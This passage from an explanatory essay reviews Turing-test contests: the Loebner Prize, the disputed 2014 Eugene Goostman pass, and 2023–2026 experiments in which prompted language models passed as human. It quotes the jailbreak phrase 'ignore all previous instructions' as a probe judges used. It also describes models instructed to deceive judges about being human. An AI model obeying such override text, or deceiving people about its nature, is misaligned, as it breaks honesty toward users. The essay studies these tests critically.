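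Floridi and colleagues also objected to any use of untrained judges. They thought that a test of intelligence should get tougher as more depends on it, just as engineers test a nuclear power station more strictly than a house's central heating. They suggested borrowing time controls from chess, with games lasting from a minute to seven hours.

In the organisers' reply to the critics, *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, Shah and Warwick (2010) checked the transcripts of the nine tests, out of 96 in the final, in which Floridi's group had taken part. The group had taken machines for humans and a human for a machine without noticing, and had been right less than 56 per cent of the time, which would fit five right answers out of nine. The chance level was not 50 per cent, because judges could also answer that both partners were human or that both were machines.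 Nine tests are too few to say how good these judges were, but the critics had written as if they had made no mistakes.

Their advice about questions may still be sound, but the episode undermines the idea that a panel of confident experts needs no checks on its accuracy. Floridi and colleagues had based their view of the programs partly on wrong verdicts, and they discovered the errors only because someone had kept the transcripts.

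Shah defended ordinary judges on other grounds, arguing that everyone will have to live with intelligent machines and so should have a say in what they are like. This is a good reason to ask the public what kind of machines it wants, but it doesn't make the public better at detecting them. She also rejected the charge of "zero progress", because hobbyists were building these programs without research grants while academics complained. In a second paper on the contest, *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, Shah and Warwick (2010) say that the programs could now recall and share information, which ELIZA could not.

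### Screening questions

Contests with long conversations had room for only a few programs, so the organisers needed a way to choose them. In 2007 Loebner tried simple questions on the entries, such as "What is a hammer for?" and "Which is faster, a train or a plane?" Others tested whether a program remembered something from earlier in the conversation. An entry did not have to answer sensibly to be accepted that year, but similar questions later decided which programs reached the final.

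A programmer can prepare for questions like these without making a program any better at comparing things. In the 2008 preliminary round, one program invited judges to ask "Which is larger? An orange or the moon". When a judge asked about a house and a mouse instead, the program failed.

By 2011 the organisers were publishing the previous year's questions in advance. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) includes both years' questions. "Which is larger, a pineapple or a pine tree?" became "Which is larger, an ant or an anteater?", and a question about a friend who plays tennis became one about a friend who plays football. Thirteen programs entered and nine reached the last stage of selection, where twelve staff and students voted for the most human-like answers. The four finalists were Rosette, Zoe, Chip Vivant and Tutor. Eugene Goostman came eighth, three years before the organisers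 of another event said it had passed the Turing test.

The answers from 2018 show how a stored reply can fail when the question changes. One program was asked how many letters there are in "abracadabra" and answered "26 letters", which would have been right for a 2010 question about the alphabet. It scored zero. When asked "Where should one look for love?", the same program replied "i don't know where" and got two points, the top mark, in the transcripts published by AISB (2018), the British society that ran the contest by then. A person might well answer that way, so an evasive reply could score as high as a factual one.

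### Adults and schoolboys

The 2011 contest had a main panel of two academics and two journalists, and a second panel of four boys from a local grammar school. Each boy spoke to the same four finalists as the adults, but for only ten minutes at a time. Both panels correctly identified the machine every time.

The rankings differed much more. The adults ranked Rosette first, with an average rank of 1.5, and Tutor last, with 3.25, while the boys ranked Rosette last, with 3.25, and Tutor joint first, with 2. Two years later a junior panel and the main panel agreed almost completely, so the difference in 2011 may have had more to do with these eight people than with age. The annual prize depended on the ranking, so it would have gone to someone else if the boys had been the main judges. The two panels agreed on whether judges failed to spot the machine, which was the condition for the larger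 prizes.

### Humans who seem like machines

At Dartmouth in 2000, at least one judge mistook three of the four hidden humans for computers. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* calls this the "confederate effect" and describes further cases from a separate set of tests at Bletchley Park in 2012.

In a side-by-side test, a judge who mistakes the human for a program votes for the program, and in 2010 one such vote decided the prize. Bruce Wilcox's program Suzette tied for second place when the organisers added up the scores after the last round. But in the third round a judge had met a confederate who was, in Wilcox's words, "all over the place", and had picked Suzette, whose replies seemed bored and irritated, as the human. No other program had fooled a judge, so Suzette won. Wilcox tells the story in Slashdot's *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* (2010),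 and in *Chatbot Suzette Fools One Judge During Loebner Prize Contest* (2010) he concedes that the judge may have "confused himself".

Brian Christian had volunteered as a confederate for the 2009 contest in Brighton to prevent this kind of result, after reading that Elbot had come within one vote of Turing's 30 per cent. The organisers told him, "You are human, so just be yourself." Christian thought this advice naive at best and at worst "like fixing the fight", because the programmers had studied thousands of past exchanges while the confederates had studied none. In the 2008 transcripts he found confederates so dull that judges apologised to them for the conversation, and one program that had a judge typing smiley faces.

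Christian prepared for months. Each of the four judges would spend five minutes talking to him and five talking to a program, then take ten minutes to decide which was human. He tried to move quickly past small talk, because programs have stored responses for it, and to break up the pattern of question and answer. He finished judges' sentences and answered questions before they had asked them. He told The Paris Review that if a judge asked about the weather, he would say it was grey and rainy, but that he lived in Seattle and was used to it. Details like this gave the judge something to follow up and had to fit with everything else he said.

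No judge took Christian for a computer, and he won the award for the "Most Human Human". He admits that he doesn't know what made the difference, and a reviewer of his book in American Scientist (2011) accused him of reading too much into the experience. The caution is fair, since there were only four judges and no way to compare his result with how he would have done unprepared. But the argument for preparing confederates doesn't depend on his result. If entrants may study old transcripts and confederates may not, a program's win rate will partly measure how much each side has prepared.

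### The prizes nobody won

The last contest, at Swansea University in 2019, had no confederates and no hidden partners. Members of the public and schoolchildren tried seventeen chatbots, knowing they were chatbots, and voted for the ones they found most human-like and best overall. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reports over 300 visitors. Mitsuku, by Steve Worswick, won both titles. Since visitors could no longer mistake a chatbot for a human, the vote measured what they liked. This suited the company behind Mitsuku, whose head of product told Built In that chatbots should identify themselves as bots.

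The requirement for the $25,000 silver medal changed. The International Herald Tribune (2001) said that a program had to fool half the judges in typed conversation. By 2014 a program had to convince three out of four judges, according to a judge in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?* The gold medal also required a program to handle sound and images. Hutchens complained in 1996 that this requirement was far beyond the technology of the time and removed the main reason to enter.

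With only four judges, the silver medal depended partly on chance. A program that judges could not tell from a person would win each vote half the time, and would get at least three of the four votes in only 31 per cent of contests. A program that fooled a judge one time in four, as Elbot did, would have about a 5 per cent chance each year, but about a 40 per cent chance of winning at least once in ten years. Under the "half the judges" version, their yearly chances would have been 69 and 26 per cent. A small panel can therefore fail a program that deserves to pass, and holding the contest every year gives a weaker program more chances to pass by luck.

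No program won a silver medal by luck, because most were much too weak. Judges could ask anything and compare each program with a real person, and from 2010 they had 25 minutes to do it. Stored jokes and changes of subject might help a program outrank its rivals, but they seldom made it more convincing than the person. The prize money may also have been too small to attract better programs. Shah quotes a New Scientist reader who thought that better chatbots already existed, but that their owners earned more by using them to lure people into clicking links to pornography and malware.

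The contest also ended before researchers began running Turing tests on large language models in 2023, so the silver medal's requirement was never tested on a program that could hold an open conversation for 25 minutes.

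## Eugene Goostman and the 30 per cent line, 2014

No program ever won Loebner's larger prizes, but in June 2014 the organisers of a different contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a program that had come second in the 2008 Loebner contest, had passed the Turing test. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who had run that 2008 contest, held the new one at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June. The second day was the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death.

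The claim that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test first appeared in a University of Reading press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (8 June 2014). Under the rule it gave, a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute typed conversations. Eugene reportedly convinced ten of the thirty judges, or 33 per cent.

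### The contest at the Royal Society

Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, describe the format as a three-party test. In each game, the judge had five minutes to divide between two partners, knowing that one was a person and the other a program. Each judge played five games, one with each of five programs, and met a different hidden person every time. Judges could raise any topic as long as they were courteous, and afterwards they marked each partner as human, machine or "unsure".

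The science writer Bennie Mols, one of the judges, recalls in Communications of the ACM that he easily recognised one of the programs. When he asked it about the situation in Ukraine, it replied that it would "get back to you tomorrow", and it later mentioned "my makers". Another judge, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, estimated that slow connections left time for only four or five exchanges with each partner.

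### From forecast to pass mark

The 30 per cent figure comes from Turing's prediction about the year 2000. Shah and Warwick had already written of "Turing's 30 per cent pass rate" in 2010, when they reported that no program had reached it in 2008, so the organisers did not pick the figure to suit Eugene. Warwick told a reporter that Turing had "clearly stated" it, according to RUSSOFT's *Did 'Eugene Goostman' Pass the Turing Test?* (2014).

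Warwick and Shah later gave a more careful defence in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015). They concede that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction, but argue that it is the only place where he gave numbers for his game, and that this amounts to setting a rule.

Stuart Shieber, the referee from 1991, rejected this reading in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). He wrote that Turing's test is whether judges can do better than chance, and that they had correctly identified Eugene almost 70 per cent of the time. In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also pointed out that Turing never made 30 per cent a condition for passing.

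Shieber and Aaronson are right about what Turing wrote. Even by the organisers' 30 per cent mark, Eugene was not the first program to pass. Cleverbot scored 59.3 per cent after four-minute conversations at a festival in India in 2011, according to Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011). Warwick said his event was different because it had unrestricted topics, independent checks and more side-by-side comparisons than any earlier event.

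### A 13-year-old from Odessa

Eugene's persona was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with a pet guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. Vladimir Veselov, who led the team behind the program, chose 13 because a boy that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing", as The Aperiodical quotes him. The boy's age excused gaps in his knowledge, and his nationality excused bad grammar and misunderstood questions.

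A conversation from a 2012 contest, printed in Slate (2014), shows how this worked. A judge mentioned coming from Manchester and asked whether Eugene had seen the Jubilee, the celebration of the Queen's sixty years on the throne. The program picked out the place name and replied, "Could you invite me to Manchester? I would be so grateful". When the judge asked again, it answered "Try to guess!" and said it knew the judge was supposed to trick it. The judge then asked about "foottball". The program probably did not recognise the misspelt word, so it replied, "Does anyone hate it? Some another topic?" When the judge corrected the spelling, the program gave a stored line about playing sports on a computer. The judge decided that Eugene was a foreign girl.

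Warwick and Shah reply that any program imitating a person needs some character, and that Eugene seldom revealed its own in the ten conversations that counted as successes. It gave its age in only one of them and mentioned Ukraine in two. But four of the six judges who called Eugene human took it for a non-native speaker of English. Its odd sentences were enough to suggest a foreigner, so judges could excuse its mistakes even when it hadn't said where it was from.

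It is hard to say how many votes Eugene gained from its persona. John Barnden, the AI professor who later checked the 2014 scores, warned in 2012 that measuring the persona's effect would require two versions of the program, one with the personality suppressed, but the 2014 contest had only one. Elbot, the 2008 winner, came second with 27 per cent, or eight judges, so Eugene won by only two votes.

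### What the ten judges decided

The press release said that Eugene had convinced ten judges it was human. The transcripts and verdicts, which Warwick and Shah published a year later, show that six of those ten judges called it human and four marked it "unsure".

The same thirty games give very different scores depending on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success for Eugene | Judges out of 30 | Share |
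|---|---|---|
| The judge calls Eugene human and the person a machine | 2 | 7% |
| The judge calls Eugene human | 6 | 20% |
| The judge calls Eugene human or is unsure about it | 10 | 33% |
| The judge is wrong or unsure about either partner | 13 | 43% |

Warwick and Shah chose the 33 per cent version, which they call strict because they could have claimed 43 per cent. Turing's forecast was about the chance of a "right identification", and they argue that a judge who is unsure has not made one. Turing's sentence can be read that way, but in his game the judge has to say which partner is which.

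If the judges had been forced to choose which partner was human, Eugene would probably have done much worse. Two of the four unsure judges had correctly marked the other partner as human, which left Eugene as the machine. Three judges had marked the person, but not Eugene, as a machine, so they would presumably have chosen Eugene as the human. Seven more had given both partners the same verdict and would have had to guess. If those seven had split evenly, Eugene would have won six or seven of its thirty games, or about 22 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

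Counting "unsure" as a success also rewards a program for saying nothing. Cleverbot sent no replies in one of its 2014 games, apparently because of a technical fault, and the judge marked it "unsure". That was one of only two successes in Cleverbot's score of 7 per cent for the whole contest. Warwick and Shah describe the case and accept that a machine could pass their test by staying silent, even if it was switched off.

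The transcripts also suggest why some judges went wrong. In the ten games, the judges sent Eugene about six messages on average, but sent the person fewer than five. Eugene often replied within seconds and ended with a question, so it took up more of the judge's attention. Judges put some of their best questions to the person instead of Eugene. One judge asked the person, but not Eugene, "How many left hands do you have?" The person answered, "The same as right hands, and how about you?" The judge marked this person as a machine, gave them 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation, and was unsure about Eugene.

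### Small panels and repeated attempts

Even if all ten verdicts are accepted, thirty games are too few to show that Eugene's true rate was above 30 per cent. A result of 10 out of 30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 19 to 51 per cent, which is compatible both with a program that deceives one judge in five and with one that judges cannot tell from a person. With one vote fewer, Eugene would have scored exactly 30 per cent and missed the threshold of "more than 30%".

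A program that deceives a quarter of judges on average belongs below the 30 per cent line, but it will still deceive ten or more out of thirty about one time in five, just by luck in which judges it meets. If it makes five independent attempts, the chance that all five fail is about 0.80^5, or 33 per cent, so it has roughly a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. The same calculation applies approximately to five equally weak programs entering one contest, since the organisers need only one success to announce a pass.

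Warwick and Shah write that a jury is enough and hundreds of judges are not required. But with 300 judges, a program with a one-in-four chance of deceiving each judge would score above 30 per cent only about one time in fifty. They also loosen the mark in that paper to "30% or more", although the press release had required more than 30 per cent. With thirty judges, that change would raise the same program's chance of passing from one in five to about one in three.

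Very simple programs can also reach a 30 per cent mark by luck. In a later experiment, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, judges picked ELIZA as the human 23 per cent of the time. At that rate, ELIZA would deceive at least ten of thirty judges about one time in eight.

Eugene had already come close to 30 per cent in June 2012, when it won a contest that the same organisers held at Bletchley Park. Shah gives its score as 29.17 per cent in a blog post, *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* There were thirty judges, but no number of votes out of thirty gives that percentage. Seven votes out of 24 would fit, and if that was the count, one more vote would have put Eugene over the line two years earlier.

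*Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, by Shah, Warwick and colleagues, describes 60 games that paired a program with a person and 30 that paired two programs. If the five programs played equally often, each played 12 games alongside a person and 12 alongside another program, which probably explains the number 24. If the 29 per cent includes the games with two programs, it isn't directly comparable with the 2014 score. In the 60 games that included a person, the five programs together deceived only eight judges, or 13 per cent.

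Warwick and Shah nevertheless see a "steady improvement" in the best program's score, from 25 per cent in 2008 to 29 and then 33. Veselov's team had worked on the program in the meantime, and it may well have improved. But these scores are 3 out of 12, probably 7 out of 24, and 10 out of 30, and an unchanged program could easily have produced them.

### The other objections

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet that a program would pass a Turing test with stricter rules by 2029. People congratulated him on winning, but he did not accept that he had won. Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, objects that posing as a child with limited English is "effectively a restriction" on the conversation, and that five minutes is short enough to fool naive judges. When he asked Goostman how many marbles are in a bowl if you put in two and then two more, it replied,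 "Not too many", and said it had forgotten the exact number.

The objection to the persona is strong. Eugene's judges could ask almost anything, unlike judges under the Loebner topic rule, but the persona meant that a failure to answer no longer told them much. Joseph Bonneau, a researcher at Princeton, took the idea further, telling Kate Knibbs of The Daily Dot that a program could pass easily by posing as someone who spoke only Bengali to judges who spoke only English. Turing allowed the machine to pretend, so the persona probably broke no rule, but it made the result much weaker evidence of conversational ability.

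Warwick and Shah have a better answer on the length of the games. Turing's forecast specifies five minutes, so games of that length were a fair way to check it. But the result depended heavily on the time limit, and Warwick and Shah admit that fooling a judge for 20 minutes would be extremely difficult for the programs of the time. As for naive judges, Turing had asked for people who were not experts on machines, and one judge who called Eugene human was a robotics expert.

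They also object to critics who chat with a program, knowing it is one, and then say that this is obvious. The objection is fair, because such a chat does not show how often the critic would be right in a blind test, and the philosophers who judged the 2008 contest had been wrong more often than they realised. But the chat can still show which questions expose a program. When Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, Eugene replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" A judge could find that answer suspicious without knowing that it came from a program.

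Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London argued that Eugene Goostman could not have passed the test because human-level AI was still a long way off. Warwick and Shah reply that the test measures only how well a machine communicates and was never claimed to measure human-level intelligence. That answers Shanahan, but it also makes the result much less significant than the "historic milestone" described in the press release.

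### How the claim spread

On 9 June, two days after the contest, Phys.org carried the press release under the headline *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history*. That version still called Eugene a "supercomputer", which the university later corrected to "computer programme". Computer Weekly's *Turing Test 2014 marks historic milestone in artificial intelligence* reported the pass as fact. Wikipedia's page on the Turing test, which normally got two or three thousand views a day, got 71,578 on 9 June.

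Critics responded within days, and Veselov agreed with much of what they said. Aaronson quotes Veselov's own summary, "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise". The critics had to argue without the transcripts, which Shah said would come out in academic papers. The transcripts appeared in June 2015, according to Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015).

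The university had stressed that the contest was independently adjudicated. Barnden and two colleagues checked the judges' scores, but that does not settle whether 30 per cent is the right threshold or whether "unsure" should count towards it. A law triggered by a university's announcement that a program had passed would have taken effect on 8 June 2014, about a year before outsiders could see that only six judges had called Eugene human.

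## Turing tests of large language models, 2023 to 2026

Eugene Goostman relied largely on stored replies, so it needed a persona to excuse the answers it could not give. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from a huge body of text to write new sentences, and can converse on almost any topic a judge chooses. Researchers began running Turing tests on these models in 2023. Since then, judges in some experiments have picked a model as the human more often than the real person, but only when researchers had told the model to play a character.

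### Games with a single partner

In the 2023 online game "Human or Not?", players chatted by text with a hidden partner for two minutes, then guessed whether it was a person or a program. More than 1.5 million people took part. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports that players who had talked to a program recognised it only about 60% of the time. The game's makers concluded that their model had passed.

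Rahimov and colleagues at Ariel University in Israel reject this conclusion. Players saw only one partner, so they had no real person to compare with the program, and two minutes left time for only four or five messages from each side. Players did not have separate roles as judge or confederate, and some answered the way they thought an AI would. This made real humans harder to recognise, which spoils the comparison a two-party test depends on.

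Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran longer two-party tests on OpenAI models. Judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time and the later GPT-4o 77 per cent, according to their later paper *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Both models were instructed to adopt a persona, and trusting judges may have raised both figures.

Language models had done much worse in tests that included a human partner. Rahimov and colleagues describe two of these. In one, judges chatted on WhatsApp for about seven minutes and identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in nine games out of ten. In the other, Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time.

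### GPT-4.5 against students and online participants

Jones and Bergen then ran three-party tests of their own. They released their first results in 2025, and the journal PNAS published the full paper in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as confederate. The judge typed to a person and a program side by side, and after at most five minutes had to pick the human. The programs waited briefly before replying, or longer for long messages, so their speed would not give them away. The experiment produced 1,023 usable games, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

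All the language models received written instructions, called a prompt. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied facts that a human participant would know, such as recent news and the payment for taking part. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA served as the weak control.

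| Program | Win rate with students | Win rate with online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, judges picked it as the human over the real person in almost three out of four games. ELIZA's score in this test was close to the 22 per cent estimated for Eugene Goostman in 2014.

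The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any change to the model. Without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a program that swaps pronouns. The two models could probably converse well but sounded like AI assistants, so their win rates were a poor measure of their conversational ability.

AI researchers use the word elicitation for the prompting, tuning and tools that bring out what a model can do in a test. A win rate always reflects both the model and the elicitation, so a developer who wanted a low score could leave out the persona.

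Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. Reporting the best of those first results would have inflated the score, but they tested the best combinations again in new games. Their 73 per cent is therefore a fair estimate for this prompt, though a better prompt might score higher.

### Fifteen minutes, and the critics

Critics had complained since 2008 that five minutes was too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen. The 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, played 396 games and could not end them early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona prompt.

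GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. The conversations had a median length of 22 messages, which gave the judges far more evidence, but they still could not reliably identify GPT-5 or LLaMa as the machine.

The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. In the five-minute games against online participants, LLaMa had won 65 per cent and ELIZA 27 per cent. Both did worse in the longer test, but neither drop is large enough to rule out chance. The gap between GPT-4.5's 76 per cent and GPT-5's 59 per cent is larger, but the model and the time limit both changed, so it is impossible to know how much each contributed.

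Rahimov and colleagues had criticised the original five-minute study for several reasons besides its short conversations. People switched between judging and being judged, which could confuse them, and nobody earned a bonus for a correct verdict. Judges also got worse as they played more rounds, although Jones and Bergen found a significant effect of experience only among the online participants. Rahimov and colleagues found it especially worrying that about a quarter of the judges' verdicts on ELIZA were wrong.

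They gave the same models an easy test and a strict one. The easy test was a two-minute chat with one partner, who was always an AI. The strict test lasted five minutes and added a human partner, a quiz on the instructions and a bonus of 50 cents for both the judge and the confederate if the judge was right. They report that an off-the-shelf model could pass the easy test but failed the strict one. Because they changed several things at once, it is unclear whether the second partner, the money or the extra time mattered most.

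The longer replication addresses the objection about time, but no participant in it earned a bonus for judging well. Jones and Bergen accept that higher stakes might make judges better at telling humans from models.

Rahimov and colleagues also argue that a machine should never score above 50 per cent, and that a higher score means the experiment has gone wrong. But judges can recognise humanity only indirectly, by comparing each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and some real people fit that idea badly. Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare expert in the 1991 Loebner contest, lost votes because she knew too much. A program can therefore beat the average person by fitting the judges' expectations better.

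### What the judges asked

Turing imagined judges asking about sums, chess and poetry, but the judges in the five-minute games tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They made small talk in 61 per cent, asking what their partners did for a living or how their day was going. In half of the games they asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences, and in 19 per cent they asked whether the partner was human. Judges often used several approaches in one game, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

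Judges were most accurate when they tried a jailbreak or typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, instead of asking these popular questions. A jailbreak is a message meant to override a model's instructions, and a typical one is "ignore all previous instructions". A language model might obey this message, which would puzzle a person.

The 1991 Loebner rules banned gibberish, one of the methods that seemed to work best for judges more than thirty years later. But Jones and Bergen do not say that strange messages or jailbreaks made judges more accurate, because few judges in the new experiments tried them, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

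Questions about the weather or human experiences were the least effective at exposing a machine. People have written a great deal about what it is like to be in love, for example, and language models learn from that writing.

Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots had no consistent effect on how accurately people judged. The students did better than the online participants with all but one type of question, possibly because they shared a campus with the confederates and could ask about slang or places to eat lunch. But they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69 per cent of the time.

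### Why typos and ignorance looked human

Judges also explained each verdict. The most common reasons concerned style, such as a typo or wording that felt more human, followed by the flow of the conversation. Some judges could cite only a feeling.

Judges tended to be more accurate when they cited a partner's ignorance as a reason for their verdict. One judge picked the human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know." Language models have read far more than any person, so a gap in common knowledge is evidence that a partner is human. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models in his experiments also won by making humanlike mistakes, and he doubted that this was the intelligence Turing had in mind.

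Typos are weaker evidence, because a model can produce them on request. Commercial chatbots usually write in correct, polite and complete sentences, so people have learned to associate that style with AI. But the style comes partly from training and instructions, and a prompt can change it. *A moral Turing test*, a paper on Google DeepMind's website, describes experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. Typos and text length were among the cues that influenced their guesses, which were right more often than chance but less than 75 per cent of the time.

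The same assumptions about AI style help explain ELIZA's 23 per cent. Some judges may have been careless, but many who picked ELIZA said it did not behave like an AI. One called it sarcastic, and another wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA's replies were probably unhelpful because it did not understand the questions, but judges used to eager, helpful chatbots mistook the unhelpfulness for a human attitude. Programmers in the Loebner contests had used rudeness to hide a program's failures, and the contrast with modern chatbots made that rudeness more convincing.

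ELIZA's low score in the control arm shows that most judges could detect a very weak program, but it doesn't show that they could detect a better program that sounded less like a typical AI assistant.

### Passing because nobody finds a difference

Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. A program fails if its win rate is so low that a program judges could not distinguish from a person would have less than a one in twenty chance of scoring that low or lower.

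The trouble is that the same win rate can pass or fail depending on the number of games. Take a program that wins 40 per cent:

| Games | Wins | Chance of doing this badly if judges were guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | about 18% | Pass |
| 300 | 120 | about 0.03% | Fail |

Judges pick out the machine 60 per cent of the time in both cases, but under the rule, failing to find a difference in the smaller test counts as showing that none exists.

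The effect gets worse as tests get smaller. A program with a true win rate of 40 per cent would pass a 30-game test about 71 per cent of the time and a 300-game test about 3 per cent of the time. Even ELIZA, with a win rate of 23 per cent, would pass a 10-game test about 70 per cent of the time.

The same problem appears in Jones and Bergen's data. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of its 76 games with online participants, or 42 per cent. That was not significantly below half, so by their criterion it passed in that group. With the students it won only 18 of 65 games and failed. Across both groups, it won 50 of 141 games, far below the half expected from guessing. Jones and Bergen treat the difference between the groups as a reason for caution, writing that the models did not "robustly pass" without the persona.

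LLaMa with a persona is a closer case. It won 49 of 108 games with students, or 45 per cent, and so passed. It would have failed with the same win rate in a study four times as large.

Jones and Bergen knew that their criterion relied on finding no difference, and they used two safeguards. The first was ELIZA, which failed clearly in both groups. This rules out the possibility that judges were guessing in every game, but a study that can distinguish a 23 per cent win rate from chance may still fail to distinguish one of 42 per cent. The second was a harder test, which required a program's win rate to be significantly above 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with its persona passed it in both groups, so the flaw in the criterion does not affect the main result.

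A simple fix is to choose a minimum win rate in advance, say 45 per cent, and pass a program only if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies above it. GPT-4.5 with a persona would pass, since its interval runs from about 67 to 78 per cent. LLaMa's interval with the students runs from about 36 to 55 per cent, so it would fail there unless more games put the whole interval above 45 per cent. Under this rule, a developer would want to hold more games instead of fewer.

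### Thirty-six games in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, used a similar criterion in a much smaller experiment. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026 and expected it to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Most of the Finns who signed up had also used language models, which might have helped them recognise one.

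The 36 participants each acted as judge and confederate at the same time. Judges sent each question to a person and the model, saw both answers together and guessed which came from the person. After at least three questions, they gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were so unsure that the researchers counted them as undecided. The model passed because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, the criterion Segersven and Henttonen had announced beforehand.

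However, with 36 games, the model would have failed only if the judges had done very well. It would still have passed by the researchers' own statistical test if the judges had been right twice as often as wrong, with 22 correct verdicts, 11 incorrect and the same three undecided. If each undecided verdict counts as half a win, the result is compatible with a true win rate for the model anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

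The verdicts on individual questions somewhat strengthen the case for the model. Judges gave 178 verdicts, of which 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided, so there is no sign that they did better than chance. The best guess is still that the model was about as convincing as the people. But the study also had no weak program like ELIZA as a control, so it does not directly show how well these judges could detect a less convincing program.

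Its most useful finding is that colloquial Finnish often misled the judges. Sixteen of them said at least once that they had recognised the human because they used it. They relied on this cue in 23 verdicts, of which two were right, fifteen wrong and six undecided. One judge asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer had a missing comma and an informal verb form, while the other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge decided that the informal answer was the human's because of how it was written. In most cases like this, the informal Finnish came from the model.

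Judges did somewhat better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models, or for signs of a personal self such as memories and tastes, but those who asked about a personal self were less confident in their verdicts. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result depended partly on what judges wrongly believed AI could not do. If so, the same model could fail a year later because people had learned that chatbots can write slang.

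### Judges who could not ask questions

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran a much larger study than the Finnish one, but very few of their judges took part in a live conversation. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026, reports 72,191 verdicts from 1,916 human judges. The judges assessed answers that 636 people and 37 AI systems had already given in six tasks. Three tasks involved language: describing a picture, naming an associated word and holding a conversation. The other three involved vision, including naming the main colour in an image and predicting where people would look.

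In most of these tests, the judge saw one answer, or a fixed conversation between two speakers, and decided whether each came from a human or a machine. The researchers call the tests "Turing-like" because the judge could not type nonsense, follow up an evasive reply or compare two answers to the same question.

The 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports that 504 judges gave 11,265 verdicts on conversations. They labelled people as human 66 per cent of the time and machines as human 53 per cent of the time. The machines would easily pass with a pass mark of 30 per cent and narrowly pass with one of 50 per cent, but they would fail if they had to be labelled human as often as people were. The results are close enough to support the researchers' claim that the gap is narrowing, but they don't show that judges were unable to tell machines from people.

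Scores also depended on who the other speaker was. Judges called BlenderBot, an older chatbot, human 67 per cent of the time when it talked to another copy of itself, but only 49 per cent of the time when it talked to a person. In conversations between two people, they called the speakers human 64 per cent of the time, so BlenderBot outscored real people when it talked to itself.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small live test in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judges were right every time, but there were only ten conversations, averaging two or three exchanges each. In three of them, the human was pretending to be a machine. GPT-3.5's replies sometimes identified it as an AI. A second live test used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled, and the judges did not get every game right.

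The study gives another reason to doubt that models that are better at imitating people are more capable. In the picture task, some models scored higher than others on standard measures of caption quality but were worse at passing for human. A good caption can be accurate in ways that few people would bother with.

Results also depend on who judges. AI specialists recognised machine answers better than other people did, and simple AI classifiers often beat human judges. However, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

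Newer models have overtaken all those tested in these studies. Zhang and colleagues used systems ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and LLaMa 3.3. The most recent model Jones and Bergen tested was GPT-5, and Segersven and Henttonen chose ChatGPT 5.2 because it was the most advanced model available on their university's service. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before PNAS published its winning score, so any rule that took effect only after a result was published would have applied to a product no longer on sale.

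### Does the persona prompt test deception?

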